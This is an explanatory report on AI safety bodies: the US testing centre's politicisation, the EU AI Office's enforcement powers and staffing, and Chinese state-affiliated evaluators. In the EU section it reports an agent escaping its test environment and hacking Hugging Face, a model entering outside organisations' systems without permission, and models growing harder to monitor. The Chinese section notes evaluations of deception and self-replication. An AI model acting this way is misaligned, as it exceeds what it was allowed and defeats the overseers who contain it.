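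Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, raised a different gap in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August (Khanna, 2026). He wrote that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although the administration had asked for them in its own Action Plan. Concern about cyberattacks and biological weapons does not explain this omission, since a report that a chatbot repeats party narratives would not help an attacker. Khanna also asked why the White House had removed both directors and blocked CAISI's reports, and wanted answers by 1 September. He described Fall's exit as another dismissal, which conflicts with the Commerce official's account that the appointment was temporary. No public document supports either account.

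### The unpublished testing framework

The order of 2 June needed a framework for how voluntary testing would work. In early August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials and companies were preparing safety measures in secret, while lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". The White House finalised the framework that month, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished.

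The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. In September the two sides reached an agreement, but the administration still refused to hand over key documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes the refusal letter, which came from Cairncross's office. This evidence is unusually good because the nonprofit shared the letter itself with the reporters.

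Detailed test results can reveal a weakness that an attacker could use, but a framework mostly sets out procedure, such as which models qualify, who tests them, and what happens after a bad result. While the framework is secret, researchers and legislators cannot tell whether the government is following its own rules, or what part the centre plays in them.

### A new name and a new reporting line

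The centre's third name came from a government-wide change in terminology. In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). By 30 September the standards agency's general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, had the new term as its title (NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017)). CAISI became CAISSI around the same time. This second renaming is little guide to the centre's work, unlike the first, in 2025, which dropped the word "safety" and came with new instructions.

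The reports about whom the centre's officials answer to were more important. On 12 October The Information wrote that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story. It cited a White House official, who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage the centre jointly with him. If so, the White House helped run the centre from about April, before the June order and the halt to publication.

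*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reports that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story cites two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the centre. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre, pointing instead to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

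Both stories reported that control was moving towards the White House, and their sources had different interests: a White House official who defended the move and former officials who feared repercussions for current staff. They differed on whether it was a formal transfer of three people, which would show up in staff lists and organisation charts, or an informal arrangement, which might not. On paper, CAISI remained a unit of the Commerce Department, with the head of NIST as its acting director.

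### Protection from politics or closeness to power

Critics fear that political officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, told the Associated Press (AP) that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should carry out such policy. The AP story compares AI with cars, for which government researchers analyse crash-test data, share it with the public and set national safety standards. CAISSI can test an American model before release only if the developer agrees, and the public has seen little of its findings since June.

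So far, there is more evidence that officials limited what the centre published than that they altered its findings. The centre published less after June, reportedly on the instruction of a White House official, but no source has shown that officials altered a finding. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a change because they cannot compare the published version with the unpublished original. Joint work offers some protection, since a partner such as AISI has its own copy of the data and could object if a shared conclusion changed.

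Defenders reply that an obscure unit inside a standards agency has little influence wherever its reports appear. ABC News reports the argument that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. More money would help, since the centre's $10 million a year is only about one-eighth of AISI's budget by the Associated Press's count. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company has an interest in this, since it would probably rather deal with one expert federal tester than with several agencies, but its request also suggests that developers do not see the centre as a body that merely does what they want.

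Events in 2026 lend some support to the case for better coordination. The Commerce Department published its agreements with three large companies and then deleted the page. A month later the White House gave other agencies work that some officials thought CAISI was already doing. In July it launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the response to software flaws, and CAISI was not on the list of participating bodies, according to Syzov. A centre with direct access to the White House might have avoided some of this confusion. But the White House wrote the June order and launched Gold Eagle, so the Commerce Department can hardly be the only source of the problem.

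By early November the promised benefits had not appeared, and the centre still had the same small budget and no permanent director. In September Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration had not said how it would monitor them. CAISSI has the staff and agreements to do part of that monitoring. The White House decides whether it gets the job and, for now, whether the public sees the results, although a bill in Congress would establish the centre in law.

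## How does the EU AI Office get the technical expertise to enforce the law?

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots and AI agents. Unlike AISI and CAISI, it is a regulator, so it can demand things that AISI can only request, and its technical staff can lead a case that ends in a fine. But its evidence has to meet a higher standard, because a company facing a large fine will pay lawyers and engineers to challenge that evidence.

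### The powers and the work they create

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. Its main powers, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, are to request information and documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a company to correct a breach or reduce a risk, and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the rules apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as a spokesman reminded developers in September.

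Even an information request, the mildest of these powers, requires someone who knows what a developer should have measured and can notice what its answer leaves out. The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

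The office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents that summer. An agent running on OpenAI models had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission. Both companies volunteered documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story. In November the Commission was asking for more information, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

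Evaluating a model takes more preparation because staff have to plan the test before they ask for access. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), each decision to request access must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline. Access can extend to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and can match or exceed what the company's own employees have. The Commission may also tell the company to switch off logs of the testers' activity, which the company could otherwise use to see the test questions and prepare for them next time.

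On paper, this is far more than AISI gets. Until August, the EU also had to rely on what companies offered. Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, told a member of the European Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary" once the new powers took effect.

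Before ordering a company to reduce a risk, staff have to judge whether a proposed safeguard would work. They may have to do so quickly, because the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the first evidence points to a breach.

Imposing a fine takes longer. The company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and its answer can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the unredacted file, so the office needs test records that opposing experts can check. The Commission has five years from the conduct it is penalizing to impose a fine. A new request for information or access restarts that period, but the total normally can't exceed ten years.

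Even with good technical evidence, enforcement may fail if the Act doesn't cover the incident. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The dispute arises because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the OpenAI agent escaped from a test. The only enforcement steps against model providers that the Commission had made public by late November were requests for information.

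### The staffing record

The office opened in 2024 inside the European Commission's digital-policy department. The Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units and two advisers. The AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The other four work on robotics, health, innovation policy and uses of AI for the public good.

The office had about 100 full-time posts in May 2025 and planned to reach 140 by the end of the year (Kroet, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). By that autumn it had more than 125 staff, and its web page still gave that figure in May 2026. In June Virkkunen put the total at more than 140, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. A Commission official gave slightly different numbers in July: 145 staff, with 38 in the safety unit and 34 in compliance (Soares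 (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The office therefore reached its target about half a year late, and half of its staff worked in the two enforcement units.

The EU AI Office hired many of its early technical staff through two recruitment rounds in March and July 2024, which produced 27 "technology specialists". According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, those who joined the safety unit include Jan Brauner from Oxford and the think tank RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI.

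In summer 2026 the Commission advertised about 40 jobs in its next round of hiring, for 2027. The jobs are for contract agents, who are temporary staff outside the permanent civil service. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026) divides them among technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. The technology specialists would build and run model evaluations, investigate possible breaches in teams with lawyers, and watch for new risks. The Commission wanted people with skills in areas including securing model weights, testing for loss of control, auditing, forecasting and AI chips.

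The first three kinds of job are in Function Group IV, the highest for contract agents, and the paralegals are in Group III. Contracts can be extended up to six years in total, but they last one year at first, so an engineer's first contract could easily end before the case they ran tests for. The call doesn't list a salary, but earlier postings at the office offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, on which EU staff pay little tax. The jobs depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

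### Why hiring was slow

Hiring for the office can take several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that the office had already lost potential recruits this way.

The Commission's rules also favour people already in the system. The European Commission's *Make a Difference*, a 2025 advertisement for a team leader in the compliance unit, gave priority to existing EU officials and people who had passed an EU recruitment competition. Others would be considered only if none of these candidates fitted. The job required at least five years of legal experience, four of them leading a team. Yet although the advertised grades ran from AD5 to AD12, an outsider would normally start at AD5 and could start no higher than AD8.

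Pay is a bigger obstacle to hiring engineers than lawyers. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the AI Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but could not compete with what AI experts are paid elsewhere. Technical staff at the top AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. The EU's fixed pay scales give managers little room to raise offers, while AISI has been able to pay above normal British civil-service rates. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

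Candidates for these jobs must be EU citizens, which narrows the field further, while AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. There is also political pressure to balance hiring across member states, though the 2025 advertisement reserved no posts for any country and set merit as the basis for selection. Siddhi Pal of interface, a Berlin think tank, called the pool of European AI talent "very small" and said that many of the best had moved to the United States or to European AI centres other than Brussels.

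The rules do allow exceptions. The Commission said in 2023 that EU institutions could employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions, when it was defending its choice of an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief competition economist. She withdrew after protests, including from President Macron of France, which may have made the Commission reluctant to try again.

### The search for a lead scientific adviser

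The lead scientific adviser guides the office's testing and evaluation of models. The Commission first looked for an adviser inside the EU institutions. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, argued that it was unlikely to find a leading AI scientist there, and that a weak appointment would make it harder to recruit other scientists. The Commission found no one suitable, as they had expected, and opened the post to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*.

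The external vacancy was open from November to December 2024 and drew dozens of applications, but the post was still empty a year later. The safety unit also had no head from the office's opening until December 2025, when Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, was appointed (Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

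The Commission named a lead scientific adviser to the AI Office in summer 2026, about 20 months after applications closed. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford. Abate studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random, including autonomous ones, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The office wrote its main rules for evaluations before anyone held the post.

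### The scientific panel

The AI Act also gives the office a panel of outside scientists. A Commission regulation of March 2025 limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), each country in the EU, the European Economic Area or the European Free Trade Association must have at least one member, no country may have more than three, and at least 80% of members must come from these countries. Applicants must also show expertise in subjects such as model evaluation or risk assessment.

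Panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, as Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports. They publish their interests, take instructions from no one and must keep companies' information confidential.

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) confirms that the Commission appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists them, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Most members work in academia. Ten come from outside the EU, EEA and EFTA countries, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage. The panel gives the office access to people it would struggle to employ. The list still included Abate in November, after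 Abate's appointment as the office's own adviser. If the list was current, Abate was both advising the office from inside and sitting on the independent body that is supposed to warn it.

The panel's strongest power is to issue a qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. It can do so if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority and must include the relevant facts, the reasons and a contact at the provider. To gather evidence, one third of the members can ask the office to request information from a company, but the office may refuse.

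An alert does not oblige the Commission to open a case. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, says that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But the binding text of Article 90, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, says only that the Commission "may" use its powers after informing the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission can then request documents, evaluate the model or require changes. It can also classify the model as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents.

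The panel seems not to have issued an alert by late November 2026, since neither the Commission's page on the panel nor its account of that month's meeting mentions one. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on alerts during the year before its full powers began in August 2026. The panel did not exist for the first ten months of that year.

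The office has already used the scientific panel's advice in enforcement. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped control, and its members then contributed questions to the office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result.

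### Evaluations from outside

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The 2026 regulation gives it three ways to find them. It can publish an open call and keep a standing list of suitable experts to choose from later without another competition. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Or it can buy the work by tender under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. A tender can bring in a team with its own equipment, but a standing list is probably quicker when a new model needs testing at short notice.

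Independent experts are harder to find for this work than for general advice, because many people who know how to test frontier models probably learned how by working with the companies that make them. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. It must also check how well the expert protects confidential information. The company under investigation can object to the choice, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

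Some of the specialist work is legal. In October 2026 the Commission's digital department published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how AI companies should divide responsibility for managing risks under the code, which is voluntary and which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The study compares the code with practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist that an official without a background in risk management could use to examine a company's answers.

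### Is the office too small?

Critics have long thought the AI Office has too few staff to enforce the law. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units should have at least 200 staff between them. In July 2026 they had 72. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, even though it has no cases to prosecute. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, said only about 35 people were working on enforcement, which is close to the size of the compliance unit alone. After the summer's incidents, Voss complained that enforcement was "not on the level" it should be (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

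The law makes people outside the EU AI Office do much of the work. Companies have to assess their own models, keep records and hand them over on request. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and Touzet wanted the office to concentrate on them. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowing, so employees can report problems that an outside inspector would not find. The panel can suggest what to ask, and contractors can run tests that the office lacks the skills or equipment to do itself.

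This reply is convincing for information requests. The office sent its first requests within about three weeks of gaining its powers, and the panel helped with later questions. Checking the answers is much harder. In an open letter in November 2026, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest largely on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

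Outside evaluators could supply part of that capacity, but the office's own staff would still have to specify the test, judge the result and defend it against the company's experts. The safety unit has 38 people, some of whom also write guidance and follow new developments, so the office could probably manage one or two such cases at a time. It would struggle if several developers had serious incidents in the same summer, as happened in 2026. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts for 2027, but the two units would still be well short of the 200 that Voss wanted.

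Enforcement also depends on whether the Commission is willing to use its strongest powers, which hiring more engineers would not settle. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different digital law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the companies the AI Office has to supervise most closely are also American. The office's staff can prepare a case against one of them, but the Commission decides whether to impose a fine, and its leaders also have to deal with Washington on trade and security.

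## Which state-affiliated institutions do this work in China?

China has no single AI safety institute with its own laboratory. Several state-backed bodies share the work, ranging from a ministry's own think tank to a loose association of universities. The researchers who study loss of control have no power over developers, and the committee whose tests affect whether a company can launch a chatbot has so far focused on forbidden content.

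| Institution | Sponsor or tie to the state | Main role | A technical product |
|---|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Government support, ministry unclear | Represents China to foreign institutes | None of its own; members present theirs |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai city government | Research on AI models and their risks | Frontier risk evaluations |
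| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Policy advice and testing | AI Safety Benchmark |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Standardization Administration, guided by the Cyberspace Administration | National standards | Safety requirements for generative AI |
| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Science ministry and Beijing city government | Research and conferences | Joint red-teaming with Singapore |
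| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Beijing city government | Safety institute for the capital | ForesightSafety Bench |
| Concordia AI | None (independent social enterprise) | Research, advice and conferences | Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform |

### A coalition to meet foreign institutes

CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to AISI. Tsinghua University, Peking University, Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and CAICT were among the founders that launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, and it did not test models. Its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, said that the government supported it, but the paper could not establish which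 ministry was behind it. Because CnAISDA is a coalition, the government did not have to choose between groups in Beijing and Shanghai that had each hoped to become the national institute.

Most of the members were already doing this kind of work. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the American think tank IAPS, had described most of them before the association existed. The association lets them meet foreigners as a group. In July 2026 it held a closed-door workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including delegates from Britain, the United States and Singapore. According to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, the computer scientist Andrew Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated evaluation, and a Shanghai AI Lab researcher presented a scale for rating how mature an organisation's AI safety practices are.

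### Ministry, city and independent bodies

CAICT is the closest of the testing bodies to a ministry. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024 with tests of content, resistance to attack, and applications. Version 2.0, from February 2026, added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The published results have been much narrower than the benchmark. In 2025 they covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse malicious tasks.

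CAICT does not name the models in its results, so readers cannot tell which developer has a problem. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, but it removes the public pressure that AISI's reports on named models can create. Even so, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, repeats his earlier judgement that CAICT stood out among three Chinese evaluation efforts for its regular updates.

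The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) holds an annual conference that attracts leading Chinese and foreign scientists. At the June 2024 conference, several Chinese panellists supported creating a national safety institute, eight months before the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared. The United States has since put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it and could make cooperation harder.

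The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance does some of the same work for the city that AISI does for Britain. Its director, Zeng Yi, is also a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the Beijing institute's main technical product, a set of frontier-risk tests. Twenty of the paper's 21 authors list the Beijing institute as an affiliation, and 18 list a laboratory at the Institute of Automation. The Beijing institute is therefore largely a second affiliation for an existing academic group, which may be why it could produce research so soon.

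Concordia AI is outside the state but works closely with state institutions. It wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Shanghai AI Lab, and it runs a platform that monitors the risks of new models. It also works with developers. Three of the eight contributors to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) work at Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. Such partnerships give Concordia access to people who can change how a model is built, but also a reason not to offend them.

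### Zones for frontier risk

The first version of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) sets out how to judge whether a model has become too dangerous to develop or release. In what Shanghai AI Lab calls E-T-C analysis, an evaluator considers where the model will operate (deployment environment), who or what might cause harm (threat source), and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible (enabling capability). For example, the same hacking skill is more worrying in an agent with internet access than in a model on an isolated computer.

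Each risk has two thresholds. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a danger that the developer should not accept. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, the developer can release the model with routine monitoring. Between the two lines, it should strengthen the safeguards and restrict the release. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development or deployment.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this method to recent Chinese and American models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and all stayed below the yellow line for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the green zone for strategic deception and self-replication,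 but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. For persuasion, most models were in the yellow zone. The laboratory could not rule out that most models also belonged there for biological and chemical risks.

Version 1.5 of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers five areas and leaves out biological and chemical risks and collusion. For this version, the researchers made the hacking scenarios more complex and tested whether one language model could manipulate another. They also studied "mis-evolution", in which an agent becomes less safe as it adds to its own memory and tools. They tested countermeasures as well as measuring risks.

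These are serious evaluations of the dangers that AISI studies, and they are published in English, where anyone can criticise them. But the laboratory sets the boundaries between the zones itself, and no Chinese law stops a company from releasing a model in the red zone. The green results for hacking are also dated. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists an August 2026 update to its monitoring platform, which reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May, Concordia had found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

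### How a test becomes a condition of release

TC260's tests have more practical force. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to assess the safety of services they offer to the public. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before launch. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a TC260 standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, sets out the assessment method and, according to its introduction, supports filing and registration.

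The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", from inciting subversion of the state to pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, and twelve are commercial violations or infringements of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, matter for sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 types of risk, and updates it at least once a month. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the model's answers by hand. They check another sample of at least 1,000 with software. In each sample, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

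Another part of the test measures refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second group must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. When tested on at least 300 questions from each group, the model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and no more than 5% of those from the second. Without the 5% limit, a company could pass the content test with a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics at all.

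The standard also bars companies from training on a data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". It requires them to assess safety again after an important update to the model.

The code GB/T marks this as a recommended standard, so ignoring it is not by itself an offence. The filing process makes it a condition of release, because officials need a way to judge assessments and the standard provides numerical criteria. Much still depends on how strictly officials check, since each company writes its own questions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the text, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

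The Chinese filing process can delay a release, but its list of 31 risks does not explicitly include help with biological weapons, autonomous hacking or loss of control. AISI, by contrast, tests for hacking skills but cannot block a release.

### Why standards come first

The emphasis on content follows from the role of the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, which polices online information. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so one document can cover political speech, data leaks and runaway AI systems. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of this idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The same test that stops a chatbot from encouraging terrorism can suppress criticism of the Party.

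Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that standards let the Cyberspace Administration exert influence without waiting for new laws. The regulator has not rushed to issue binding rules since those on generative AI. Regulated companies also helped to draft the 2025 standard. They know what is technically possible, but they were helping to write a test that they have to pass. The 41 drafting organisations include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

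In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, with a CAICT official among the vice-chairs. By May the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards at a meeting of more than 350 people, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Zhou has called for the group to anticipate frontier risks, but its six priorities for 2026 relate more to current products. They include agents, guardrails, data protection and chatbots that imitate people, and none is devoted to loss of control or weapons.

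The two agendas overlap in work on agents. An AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly in China in early 2026, and several agencies warned about leaked data and malicious plug-ins. TC260 then drafted a guide to using OpenClaw safely. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a later TC260 report that proposed eight standards for agents. Most of the report concerns everyday failures, but it includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would also help against loss of control.

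TC260's broadest statement of its views is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which it has revised every year since 2024. In the preface to version 3.0 (2026), the committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself and could develop faster than humans can predict or control. It also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". The framework has no legal force, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the television programme *News 1+1* that regulators could still measure companies against it.

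### What foreigners can read

A document's language is a fair guide to its audience. CnAISDA's website was only in English when the institute appeared, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* noted. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. Shanghai AI Lab's risk reports are in English, and Framework 3.0 is in both English and Chinese.

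The material that Chinese companies have to work with is harder for foreigners to follow. TC260 published the 2025 standard in Chinese, and the full English translation came out in May 2026, almost seven months after the standard took effect. CAICT reports its test results mainly in Chinese, and many foreign readers depend on Ding and Concordia for summaries. Someone reading only the English documents would probably overestimate the share of Chinese work on frontier risk.

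### How much influence do they have?

Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as a victory for a small group of well-connected experts who are sincerely worried about catastrophe. They cite as evidence of influence an April 2025 Politburo session on AI, whose official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks" and called for monitoring and emergency response systems. They caution that the government probably backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and that CnAISDA had not led to rigorous domestic testing of Chinese models.

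Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* is more sceptical. It describes CnAISDA as a loose network without a secretariat, possibly a sign that the government had not decided on its approach. Geopolitechs later predicted that a world AI organisation China was then planning would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. China has since established that organisation in Shanghai, but CnAISDA was still hosting foreign delegations in July 2026, so the prediction has not yet come true.

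University presidents in China are generally Party officials, and China Media Project argues that the Party's goals for AI tightly constrain individual scientists and companies. Scientists have still discussed extreme risks in public. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing about AI, and People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, interviewed Zeng about superintelligence in January 2026. These examples don't show that either scientist could publish a finding that embarrassed the government or a favoured company.

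These institutions have access to officials, but their influence on developers looks weaker. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese AI companies generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. Concern about frontier risk is also far from universal among the state's advisers. A November 2025 CAICT report, for example, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to AI Safety in China.

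### November 2026

A year later, on 16 November 2026, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a more alarmed essay signed Qing Yuan. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same post notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down. The warning takes up one sentence of the long essay, which is mostly about unequal access to AI, fragmented international rules and rivalry between states.

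On 3 November, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, from development to use. Caixin noted the next day that China still had no national AI law. Standards for development could apply to a model before it is offered to the public, whereas the current filing process applies mainly to public services.

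A group of legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has already drafted possible provisions on frontier risk for such a law. They propose that developers of foundation models, the large models on which many applications are built, should monitor for loss of control and take technical measures to prevent a catastrophe. If legislators adopted that duty, regulators would need tests for compliance, and Shanghai AI Lab's zones or the frontier categories in CAICT's benchmark would be the obvious starting points.

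## What do think tanks with technical teams produce that others do not?

A think tank studies policy and tries to influence it, but has no power to make rules. CAICT in Beijing belongs to a ministry, but most American and British think tanks are outside government and are funded by gifts, grants and contracts. Think tanks with technical teams turn what engineers know into categories, standards and proposals that an official or a company can use. A prominent example is the American think tank RAND's five-level scale for how well a company protects its model weights.

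### How a policy think tank works

Clients, such as government departments, pay for some studies to answer a particular question. Think tanks start others themselves and fund them from donations, as RAND does with much of its AI research. Donors still influence the choice of subject, because a think tank can hire biosecurity experts only if someone will pay for work on biosecurity.

Colleagues or outsiders usually review the draft before publication, and RAND requires peer review for all its research reports. Researchers then take the results to decision-makers in person. For example, RAND's job advertisement *Research Lead* describes a post that involves leading contact with the White House, regulators and foreign governments, turning technical conclusions about AI security into recommendations, and organising briefings and roundtables.

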